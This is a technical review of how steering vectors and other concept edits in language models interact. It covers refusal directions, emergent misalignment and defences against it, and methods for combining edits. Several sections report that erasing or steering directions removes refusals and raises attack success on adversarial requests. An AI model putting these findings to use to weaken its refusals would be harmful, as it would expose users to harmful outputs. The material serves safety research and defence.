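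The researchers then traced which connections between the model's components carried each vector's effect. For the difference-in-means vector, about a tenth of the connections reproduced 85 percent of the effect. The sets of connections for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90 percent, and a set found with one vector also worked for the others. Random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10 percent of the effect. Two edits with a small cosine between them can therefore depend on almost the same components.

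Steering vectors can have fairly high cosines with one another and still have no effect on the model. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors from different test settings had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them did not change the model's behaviour.

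### Angles and errors in unedited models

Angles have done better at predicting when an unedited model will fail to combine two concepts. A model may know who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, but get the birth year of the author of *1984* wrong. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, predict such errors from the activations for the two separate questions, without running the combined one. For n relevant vectors a₁ to aₙ, they define

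interference = the largest value, over all i, of (1/n) × (sum of |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)| over all j ≠ i)

With two vectors, this is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them. Before measuring the angles, they subtract the average activation for each cluster of similar prompts, because differences in topic and format would otherwise dominate the measurement.

Lu and colleagues tested only questions for which the model could answer both parts separately. In Llama 3.2 3B, groups of questions with more interference had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.855. OLMo 7B and Qwen2.5 14B gave similar results. The interference score also helped predict errors when models answered factual questions in other languages, except for Chinese on Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen may represent those facts directly in Chinese, so it has nothing to combine.

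The correlation of −0.855 is between averages over groups of questions. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual questions, so the score would predict a single error less well.

Angles might also work better here than for edits. A combined question has one outcome, right or wrong, so a symmetric score is not a problem. The concepts also come from ordinary text, whereas an edit can push an activation outside its usual range. The result supports the idea that overlapping representations interfere, but it does not establish that the same holds for stacked edits.

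### Forecasts that include later layers

An angle gives an exact forecast only at the layer where it was measured. Ong and colleagues tried to extend the forecast by including what happens next. They fitted a matrix W that predicts activations four or five layers after the edit from those at the layer of the edit, using only unedited runs. If vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i, and rⱼ is a linear probe that detects behaviour j at the later layer, the predicted side effect is

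rⱼ·(Wvᵢ)

This prediction can differ depending on which behaviour in a pair is changed, because each behaviour has one vector for changing it and another for detecting it.

The table shows how well each prediction ranked the side effects of held-out steering vectors. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering. The last row compares one half of the measurements with the other.

| Prediction | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
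|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Repeated measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The full forecast beat the cosine in all three models but still fell far short of the repeated measurements. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. It was less accurate at identifying the largest changes than a simple average of how much each behaviour had changed under other steering vectors.

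Developers therefore have good reason to test a pair of edits early when the cosine is large, but they still need to test pairs with a cosine near zero. Ong and colleagues make this point about safety, noting that vectors with little overlap with the refusal direction could still affect refusal.

Even a perfect forecast of each edit's effect alone would not fully predict how edits combine. A linear forecast always predicts zero interference between two edits, because W(v₁ + v₂) equals Wv₁ + Wv₂. Predicting a sudden loss of refusal, like the one that occurred when a truthfulness edit doubled in strength, would require a nonlinear model of the later layers. Kang and colleagues compared the cosines between their nearly orthogonal vectors with the results of combined edits, but the clearest link they found involved only two languages in one model.

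## How do concept edits interact with alignment put in by fine-tuning?

Developers make a chat model by starting with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and fine-tuning it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, in a stage called post-training. If the base model has weights W₀ and post-training changes them by Δ, the chat model has weights W₀ + Δ, and every later concept edit changes weights that already include Δ.

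We can therefore treat post-training as the first edit in the stack, although nobody chose its directions. It may move the directions that later edits rely on, and later edits may undo some of its effects. Developers can also apply a concept edit during fine-tuning to influence what the model learns.

### Which directions post-training moves

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with two post-trained versions. One had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example conversations. The other, the Instruct version, had gone through every stage of post-training. In each model, the researchers used a difference in means to estimate a truthfulness direction from true and false statements and a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests.

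The truthfulness direction hardly differed between the base and Instruct models. On six sets of statements, a probe from the base model classified the Instruct model's activations about as accurately as the Instruct model's own probe, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 points. The base direction also worked for steering. Du and colleagues measured how far adding a direction shifted the model between answering "TRUE" and "FALSE", as a share of the largest possible shift. In the Instruct model, the base direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 and the model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88.

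Refusal directions transferred much less well. The table shows the percentage of replies that began with a refusal.

| Model | Edit and requests | No edit | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Erasure, harmful | 21 | 17 | 17 |
| SFT | Erasure, harmful | 99 | 79 | 99 |
| Instruct | Erasure, harmful | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Base | Addition, harmless | 1 | 59 | 59 |
| SFT | Addition, harmless | 1 | 100 | 85 |
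| Instruct | Addition, harmless | 0 | 100 | 8 |

In the Instruct model, the base direction had almost no effect. In the SFT model, adding the base direction caused many refusals, but erasing it prevented none. Transfer from post-trained models back to base models works better.

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. But the base model may have no well-formed refusal direction to change. It refused only a fifth of the harmful requests, so the difference between its average activations may mostly reflect the topics of the requests. In either case, editing or protecting refusal requires estimating the direction again after post-training. The angle between truthfulness and refusal in the base model is not a reliable estimate of the angle in the chat model, because only the truthfulness direction carries over.

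Personality traits behave more like truthfulness. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied persona vectors, which are difference-in-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy, rudeness or evil intent. They used OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish copies of the model from many points in its training. Vectors estimated after 0.22 percent of pretraining could already steer the finished chat model.

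The earliest of these vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. If steering worked only through the final direction, an early vector of the same length would have about 30 percent of the final vector's effect. Later vectors had stronger effects, but a low cosine between vectors from two versions of a model does not mean that a vector from one version will fail to steer the other.

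The evil and sycophancy vectors lost strength mainly during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Post-training seems to make the model respond less to these directions without replacing them. Zeng and colleagues also found that vectors can transfer between fine-tuned variants. When the standard method failed to extract a vector for a trait, they could recover one from a related variant.

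### Steering against over-refusal

Safety-trained models often refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. An edit that reduces this over-refusal has to change one result of post-training while preserving a closely related one, the refusal of harmful requests. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* tested five methods for this on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

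One of the methods, partial orthogonalisation, estimates a false-refusal direction f by comparing harmless requests that sound dangerous with ordinary harmless ones, and a true-refusal direction t by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. It subtracts from f its component along t, then erases the remaining direction from the model, which leaves the read-out along t unchanged at the point of the edit. The table shows the method's scores before and after the edit.

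| Model | Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | Safety on ordinary harmful requests | Safety on adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 93% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 91% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 96% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 72% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

The edit passed the ordinary safety check in every model but made them all less safe on adversarial requests, which are worded to get around refusal. The other four methods had the same result, even though their training data included refusals of harmful requests. Safety on adversarial requests fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. General knowledge and mathematics scores changed little, except with one method that trains the vector directly.

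The activations suggest that this happens because adversarial wording moves a harmful request close to the region where the model represents harmless ones. An edit that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region therefore affects both kinds of request. Keeping the edit perpendicular to t gives little protection, because t comes from ordinary harmful requests and may not describe what triggers refusal of disguised ones.

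### Can the safety cost be removed?

Steering vectors for other behaviours can weaken refusal too. As the regression on cosines showed, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction often predicts the damage, but removing that overlap repairs only a small part of it. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore learn which direction r to remove. Their method, CAST, replaces the steering vector v with

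v − r(r·v), rescaled to the length of v

It chooses r to make refusals of harmful requests as likely as possible, subject to two constraints. The model's replies on the target behaviour must stay close to those the original vector produces, and refusals of harmless requests must not become more likely.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over the three behaviours and seven types of prompt.

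| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept an average of 88 percent of their intended effect in the larger Qwen model and slightly more than 100 percent in the other two models. They also worked against three types of adversarial prompt that the optimisation had not used. When the researchers dropped both constraints for the corrigibility vector in Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

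Li and Kasneci conclude that the safety cost comes from a separable component of the steering vector. However, their method has more freedom than this description implies. Let d be any unit vector less than 90 degrees from v. If r points along v − (v·d)d, then

v − r(r·v) = (v·d)d

After rescaling, this vector has the original length and points along d. By choosing r, the optimisation can therefore turn v into any vector of the same length that is less than 90 degrees away, so it is in effect searching half of the space for a safer steering vector. Removing more learned directions and rescaling gives the same set of possible vectors, which helps explain why removing two, four or eight had no clear advantage over removing one. The results show that a safer vector with a similar effect exists, but not that the original vector divides neatly into a useful part and a harmful part.

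Comparing vectors gives better evidence for a common component. The directions learned for the three behaviours had pairwise cosines of 0.24 to 0.84, far higher than unrelated directions would have in a space with thousands of dimensions. Part of this similarity may come from the steering vectors, since each learned direction overlaps with the vector it repairs.

Li and Kasneci then averaged the three learned directions in the smaller Qwen model and removed the average from a sycophancy vector, which was not used in the optimisation. The original sycophancy vector raised attack success by 10.6 points, and the repaired one by 4.7. A direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself worked better, bringing attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. The shared direction therefore accounts for some of the damage, but each vector also needs its own correction. This test provides little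 evidence about whether the shared repair preserves a strong effect, because the original vector raised the sycophancy score by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale.

A shared component would matter more in a stack than in a single edit. Suppose three steering vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along the same safety-degrading direction, and their remaining parts are at right angles to one another. When the vectors are added, the shared component triples to 0.9, while the length of the remaining part grows only by a factor of √3. Li and Kasneci applied one vector at a time, so their experiments do not show whether such a stack would weaken refusal.

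A linear shift along one refusal direction cannot explain all the damage in Llama. With several types of adversarial prompt, strong steering raised attack success whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector. Such a shift would have strengthened refusal in one of the two cases.

### Erasing a concept during training

Developers can also apply edits during training. Much of the research on this aims to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

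Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in July 2025. Researchers decide which features of a sparse autoencoder represent unwanted concepts and erase those features' directions throughout fine-tuning. They then run the finished model without the erasure.

The erasure affects learning as well as the activations. Let E be the erasure of a direction u, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the edited activation Ex. The gradient with respect to the original activation x is then

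Eg = g − u(u·g)

The gradient passed back through the edit has no component along the concept direction u. It therefore gives the earlier layers no signal to use the concept, and training has to fit the examples in some other way.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, with 32 and 24 billion parameters. But the method needs a sparse autoencoder for each model and a person to interpret the features, and nobody had tested it on a wider range of models. The paper also found that emergent misalignment is less consistent in models of up to this size, so two successes are limited evidence.

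### Adding a trait during training

In preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in their 2025 work on persona vectors, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that fine-tuning then doesn't have to shift the model's weights along that direction to fit the data.

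A simple linear case shows how this works. Suppose the training examples are easiest to fit when a trait's read-out is higher by t. Without steering, the weights learn to raise it by t. If the developer adds a units of the trait during training, the weights need to supply only the rest:

change after the vector is removed = t − a

With t = 2 and a = 1.5, the finished model's trait read-out is 0.5 higher than before fine-tuning, instead of 2 higher. If the data don't encourage the trait, t is zero and the read-out ends 1.5 lower than it started.

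Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, found that with medical data that did not encourage bad behaviour, preventative steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their starting levels to almost zero. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU hardly changed.

In their other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, which also made it more likely to hallucinate. They compared preventative steering with subtracting the hallucination vector from the fine-tuned model at run time, using strengths that returned hallucination to its original level.

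| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuned, subtraction at run time | 37% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 79% |

Both edits target the same direction, but timing matters because the model can learn the facts in a way that works with an edit made during training. An edit made afterwards disturbs whatever the model has learned along that direction.

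Chen and Arditi did not measure refusal. Tang, Murillo and colleagues did, using three models, in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026). They fine-tuned each model on data that encourages hallucination or sycophancy, both without steering and with preventative steering at increasing strengths. The table compares training without steering to training with the strongest steering. Attack success is measured on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

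| Model and trait | Trait score at highest strength | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, highest strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
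| Qwen 2.5 14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

Without steering, the trait scores were between 89 and 100 percent, so the hallucination vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across the steering strengths in each series.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training on the hallucination data weakens refusal and that preventative steering counteracts this. Their explanation fits the linear case. If the hallucination vector also points away from refusal, adding it during training supplies part of the shift away from refusal that the data would otherwise produce, so the weights learn less of that shift.

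This side effect is the opposite of the one Mahmoud and colleagues found, where pushing a model away from false answers weakened refusal. The two hallucination directions probably represent different things. A vector for inventing an answer instead of admitting ignorance could include a general willingness to answer, and learning less of that willingness would preserve refusal.

Other safety tests were less reassuring. On XSTest, the larger Qwen model still answered 37 to 43 percent of unsafe requests at the higher strengths of the hallucination vector. In every model, the sycophancy vector improved measured safety on at least one benchmark and worsened it on at least one other. Each result comes from a single training run.

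Tang and colleagues suppressed hallucination much less than Chen and Arditi did. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, but Tang and colleagues steered at only one and used data that directly encouraged hallucination, so their vector may have been too weak to supply all of the shift.

### Penalising features instead

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, leave the activations alone during training but penalise some of the changes. They first fine-tune one copy of a model until it becomes broadly misaligned, then look for sparse autoencoder features that changed. They keep 20 features that can cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned copy. For a feature that increases with misalignment, the penalty on a new training run is

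max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is the feature's current value and z₀ is its value in the original model on the same text. The penalty is zero unless z rises above z₀, so the model can still change in other ways. Features that decrease with misalignment are penalized for falling below z₀ instead.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give bad advice or write insecure code in six domains. They wanted it to learn this behaviour without becoming misaligned elsewhere. On average, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93 percent and reduced performance on the intended task by 4 percent. The share of incoherent replies rose by 2.7 percentage points. The features came from the financial-advice model but also worked in the other domains.

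The penalty gave a better trade-off than preventative steering, run-time steering or a general penalty on changes to the model's output. Penalising random features did not reduce misalignment, so the choice of features mattered.

### Is there a safety subspace to protect?

If post-training stored safety in its own subspace, developers could prevent later training from changing that subspace. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the weights changed most between each base model and its aligned version. They repeated the analysis with weight changes from training on safety data alone.

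In their first test, they fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful replies, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the leading directions of Δ. Useful and harmful updates had the same share of their squared length in these directions. Keeping the leading directions preserved more of both the mathematics gain and the harm than keeping random directions did. The leading directions seem to strongly influence behaviour in general.

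In the second test, the researchers mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, at 20 percent of the total, and removed the part of the update in the leading directions. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together, so the removal did not separate the two. There may be some separation in the largest Qwen model. When the researchers kept half of the directions, accuracy was 75 percent whether they kept the leading directions or a random subspace, but harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.60 with the leading directions and 1.48 with the random subspace.

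In the third test, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates. The harmful update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the alignment update. The reverse would be expected if safety had its own subspace, because alignment and harmful fine-tuning should both change it, in opposite ways. In the fourth test, activations for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations for mathematics problems.

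These results are strong evidence against building a safety filter from the largest weight changes in alignment training, but they do not rule out a small safety subspace. The overlap score in the last two tests is the average squared cosine of the principal angles, so it can be low even when two subspaces share a direction. Two 200-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular score only 0.005, while two random subspaces of that size in 4,096 dimensions score about 0.05.

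The activation test can also miss differences between two groups of prompts, because groups that vary along the same directions can still have different averages. The usual refusal direction is such a difference in averages, so the fourth test does not contradict the finding that erasing this direction removes most refusals.

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that the problem is the choice of coordinates. It models activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which matter for safety, and proves that under this model a method based on sparse autoencoders can recover the safety subspace with arbitrarily small error, while direct estimation from the original activations always leaves some error. How well this holds in practice depends on how closely real activations fit the model. Mahmoud and colleagues' protected refusal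 subspace, which also used sparse autoencoder features, did keep most refusals intact during harmful fine-tuning.

### Further training after an edit

Zeng and colleagues leave open whether persona vectors survive fine-tuning. For an erasure in the weights, we can work out when further training will undo it. The edited matrix W′ = W − uuᵀW writes nothing along u. One step of plain gradient descent with step size η changes it to W′ − ηgaᵀ, where a is the matrix's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The new matrix writes along u again:

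uᵀ(W′ − ηgaᵀ) = −η(u·g)aᵀ

This is zero only if u·g is zero or the input is zero. So if the new data are easier to fit with the concept than without it, the first training step starts to restore the concept. Projecting u out of every update or repeating the erasure after training prevents this, but the model can still learn to represent the concept along a different direction.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs of such rerouting. Their penalty worked well for one pass through the training data, but misalignment gradually returned when they continued training with the penalty still active and strong. To test whether later layers, which the penalty did not reach, were responsible, they froze those layers, and misalignment still returned.

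The researchers then replaced the model's activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model at each token it generated, which eliminated the misalignment. The signal must therefore have been present at that layer, outside the 20 penalised features. They searched the same layer again and found more features that could steer the model towards misalignment. When they penalised both sets from the start, misalignment stayed lower during extended training.

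Removing a safeguard after training may be riskier still. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes one defence that suppressed emergent misalignment during fine-tuning but failed after a little further training without it. A developer who fine-tunes an edited model therefore has to test the edit again.

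## Can edits be designed to compose?

Most of the stacks described so far combine edits that researchers made separately. Several newer methods are designed for combining edits. They make steering vectors perpendicular, set activations to chosen values, rotate activations, or learn when and how strongly to apply each edit.

### Making the vectors perpendicular

When steering vectors overlap, each one changes the other concept's read-out. An obvious remedy is to make the vectors perpendicular before adding them, and there are two common ways to do it. The Gram–Schmidt procedure keeps the first vector, subtracts the second vector's component along it, and rescales what remains to unit length. Symmetric orthogonalisation changes all the vectors together. If the unit vectors are the columns of U and G is their Gram matrix UᵀU, it replaces

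U with UG^(−1/2)

When two directions are 60 degrees apart, Gram–Schmidt turns the second vector by 30 degrees, while symmetric orthogonalisation turns each vector by 15 degrees. The table shows how adding one unit of each new vector changes the read-outs along the original directions.

| Vectors | Vector 1 changes read-outs 1 and 2 by | Vector 2 changes them by | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
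| Original | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Gram–Schmidt, vector 1 first | 1 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.87 | 1 and 1.37 |
| Gram–Schmidt, vector 2 first | 0.87 and 0 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.37 and 1 |
| Symmetric | 0.97 and 0.26 | 0.26 and 0.97 | 1.22 and 1.22 |

Gram–Schmidt favours whichever vector comes first. The first vector keeps its full effect, and the second no longer disturbs the first concept, but the first vector still raises the second concept's read-out by 0.5. Symmetric orthogonalisation treats the two vectors alike and leaves a smaller disturbance in each concept.

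Neither method removes the overlap completely. The new vectors are perpendicular to each other but not to both original directions, which later components may still read. Solving Ga = w gives the strengths that isolate each read-out, but the two vectors they produce are 120 degrees apart in this example.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested orthogonalisation on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered one trait at a time, up and then down, and a judge model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The table shows the difference in scores between steering up and steering down, averaged over the five traits. Partial removal subtracts half of the overlap between vectors whose cosine exceeds 0.5 in absolute value.

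| Model and vectors | Change in the target trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, partial removal | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, symmetric | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral 8B, original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral 8B, partial removal | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ministral 8B, symmetric | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The side effects remained. Perpendicular vectors reduced the largest one by only 7 percent in Llama and 15 percent in Ministral. Steering Llama towards openness with these vectors raised extraversion by 3.0 points, slightly more than it raised openness. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model along a broad social axis instead of changing one trait. The judge may contribute to this pattern if it scores livelier, friendlier replies higher on several traits at once.

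They also report that Gram–Schmidt destroyed the meaning of some vectors. In Llama, steering towards conscientiousness lowered it by 3.0 points, and steering towards extraversion lowered it by 3.1. Gram–Schmidt cannot reverse a vector, because what remains after the subtraction always has a positive inner product with the original. But they used a QR decomposition, and standard QR software can return vectors with their signs flipped. Multiplying the two vectors by −1 would probably have restored their intended effects.

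Orthogonalisation may have other drawbacks. Fluency was lower than in the group's earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), which reports that strict orthogonality made steering much less effective. In that paper, the vectors for extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, so making them perpendicular changed them a lot. Vectors that are already nearly perpendicular need less correction. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards nervousness changed carelessness only 18 percent as much as it changed nervousness, although this is a single pair of traits.

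Another way to reduce overlap is to refit each vector with the earlier ones already applied. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trained its vectors in sequence this way, which lowered the cosines between them and kept text coherent at strengths where plain addition did not. Refitting cannot change a difference-in-means vector at the layer where an earlier vector was added, because the addition shifts both means equally. The benefit has to come from later layers or from another way of fitting the vectors.

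### Setting values instead of adding vectors

A chatbot for psychotherapy should be warm but not sycophantic, and the vectors for these traits overlap. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, try to separate such traits by setting each one to a chosen value. If two edits set read-outs one after the other, the second disturbs the first. The researchers therefore describe the activation by its coordinates z, the amounts of each steering vector that add up to its component in their span:

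z = G⁻¹Uᵀx

x becomes x + U(t − z)

Here t holds the target coordinates. Each edit changes only its own coordinate, so the order of edits doesn't matter. The method needs little computation and no training, but the researchers first test each vector over a range of strengths and keep the interval in which it works steadily.

However, setting a concept's coordinate to 0 does not always make its read-out 0. If the gender and age directions are 60 degrees apart, a gender coordinate of 0 and an age coordinate of 1 give the activation (0.5, 0.866). Its gender read-out is 0.5, so a component that reads along the gender direction still receives part of the age signal.

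The formula also shows that these coordinates make no difference to plain addition. If t = z + a, the edit becomes x + Ua, the ordinary sum of the vectors. Yet the paper reports different results for the two. Steering Llama 2 7B Chat away from sycophancy and towards warmth gave a warmth score of 30 with ordinary addition and 42 with addition in the new coordinates, so the two versions must have differed in strength or in some implementation detail. Setting the coordinates instead of adding to them gave 43, below the unedited model's 61.5, so the edit against sycophancy still reduced warmth.

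Ogasawara and colleagues then took pairs of traits whose vectors had cosines of 0.62 to 0.87 and measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the strength of the other edit. The standard deviation averaged 1.51 with addition and 0.83 with coordinates. When they set the read-outs in sequence, it was 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set second, an average of 0.67. Compared with the sequence, coordinates therefore spread the interference evenly between the traits without reducing the total.

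Those scores come from the model's preference between two fixed answers. When a judge scored generated text instead, setting read-outs in sequence hardly changed the traits, and coordinates gave a somewhat wider range of control than addition. On Qwen3 8B, again scored with fixed answers, coordinates gave a slightly narrower range than addition on average.

They also steered truthfulness, toxicity and bias together in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often the model preferred the better of two answers.

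| Edit | TruthfulQA | Toxigen (toxicity) | BBQ (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 89.0% | 59.5% |
| Addition | 54.0% | 81.0% | 59.0% |
| Read-outs set in sequence | 84.0% | 96.0% | 72.0% |
| Coordinates set together | 78.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |

Setting values worked far better than adding vectors, but using orthogonal coordinates did slightly worse than the simpler sequence on all three tests. The table does not include results for each edit alone, so it cannot show how much the edits interfered.

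### One rotation for several attributes

Adding vectors also changes an activation's length. ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, preserves the length by making one rotation for all the attributes. For each attribute k, it takes the unit difference in means bₖ and a second axis that captures the main remaining variation between contrasting texts. It combines these axes into one subspace, with projection P. For each token's activation h, it then computes

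gₖ = max(0, −bₖ·h)

t = the sum of gₖbₖ over all attributes, scaled to unit length

h becomes h − Ph + ‖Ph‖t

If every gate gₖ is zero, the token already has all the desired attributes and ORBIT leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the formula is equivalent to jointly erasing the subspace and then adding a vector with the same length as the erased part.

This can remove an attribute that needed no correction. Suppose two attributes have perpendicular directions and read-outs of −0.1 and 3, with nothing along the other axes. Only the first gate opens, so t points along b₁, and the first read-out becomes 3 while the second becomes 0. If the first read-out had been +0.1, ORBIT would have changed nothing. ORBIT edits only the input to each attention or MLP block and leaves the residual stream intact, so the damage does not pass directly to later layers.

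ORBIT generally did better than addition on two benchmarks, one of conversational tones and one of personality traits. Depending on the model and benchmark, ORBIT improved 53 to 81 percent of the targets with two attributes and 39 to 72 percent with three. Addition never improved more than 58 percent. These figures come from the paper's table, and its text gives lower figures for some of the same comparisons. Separate rotations worked poorly. Rotating for sycophancy and then empathy in Llama 3.2 3B raised the empathy score from 6.75 to 7.31, while the reverse order left it at 6.75, and neither order noticeably increased sycophancy.

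Much of the improvement seems to come from an optional step that adds a vector after the rotation. Averaged over pairs of traits in Qwen 2.5 7B, the target score was 2.13 with no edit, 2.43 with rotation alone, and 3.51 with an added vector of standard strength. The method still needs addition, although its gates limit where the addition acts.

The evidence for larger stacks is weaker. With four and five tones in Llama 3.1 8B, ORBIT scored 5.16 and 4.90, compared with 4.64 and 4.58 for addition. The paper gives no unedited scores for these sets, but the unedited model scored 5.16 with three tones, so possibly neither method improved on the unedited model.

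Accuracy on six short benchmarks mostly stayed within three points of the unedited model's. Ghasemi and colleagues did not report whether the edits weakened refusal, although the traits they edited included deception and evil, which safety training normally suppresses.

### Choosing which tokens to edit

Two overlapping vectors interfere at a token only if both act on it. In MAT-Steer, which Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, each vector θₖ has a gate that depends on the token:

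x becomes x + the sum of gₖ(x)θₖ

gₖ(x) = sigmoid(wₖ·x + bₖ)

A sigmoid keeps each gate between 0 and 1, and the method rescales the edited activation to its original length. If two gates each opened fully on a random fifth of the tokens, both would be open on 4 percent of them. Attention in later layers could still combine the effects of the two edits.

Training fits the vectors and gates together by minimising a sum of four terms:

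- Alignment measures the difference between the distribution of edited activations from undesirable examples and that of activations from desirable ones. Unlike a difference in means, it also compares features such as the spread of the activations.
- Preservation penalises open gates on desirable examples.
- Sparsity penalises open gates on undesirable examples, so that only the most useful edits act.
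- Orthogonality penalises the squared cosine between each pair of vectors.

A single set of vectors and gates made Llama 3.1 8B more truthful, less toxic and less biased at the same time. The table compares it with ITI, the truthfulness edit by Li and colleagues, and LITO, a later steering method.

| Edit | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| ITI | 52.7% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
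| LITO | 58.6% | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

Orthogonality contributed the least. Alignment alone raised TruthfulQA accuracy to 53.8 percent. Accuracy rose to 54.4 percent with orthogonality added, 55.5 with preservation and 56.7 with sparsity. Perhaps the vectors overlapped little to begin with, or their overlap mattered less than editing too many tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that choosing the right tokens matters more than choosing fewer. Their comparison does not establish this, because it appears to mix models. Its scores for the unedited model match those the paper gives elsewhere for Qwen 2.5 7B, but its MAT-Steer scores match those for Llama.

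Other groups have had trouble with MAT-Steer. Ogasawara and colleagues could not fully reproduce the data split or adapt the code. Ghasemi and colleagues used the method to try to make replies more helpful, more coherent and shorter, but it had the opposite effect on all three. A third group, which developed contextual gates, found that the second attribute often had little effect. These failures may reflect poor tuning, since the method requires a search over layers and penalty weights, but a developer would face the same difficulty.

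### Adapting the strength of each edit

The third group, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, keep the steering directions fixed and learn only their strengths. At every layer, their edit is

x becomes x + the sum of (wₖ·x + bₖ)uₖ

Unlike MAT-Steer's gates, these strengths can be negative. The formula includes both basic edits as special cases. With w = 0 it adds a constant vector, and with w = −u and b = 0 it erases u.

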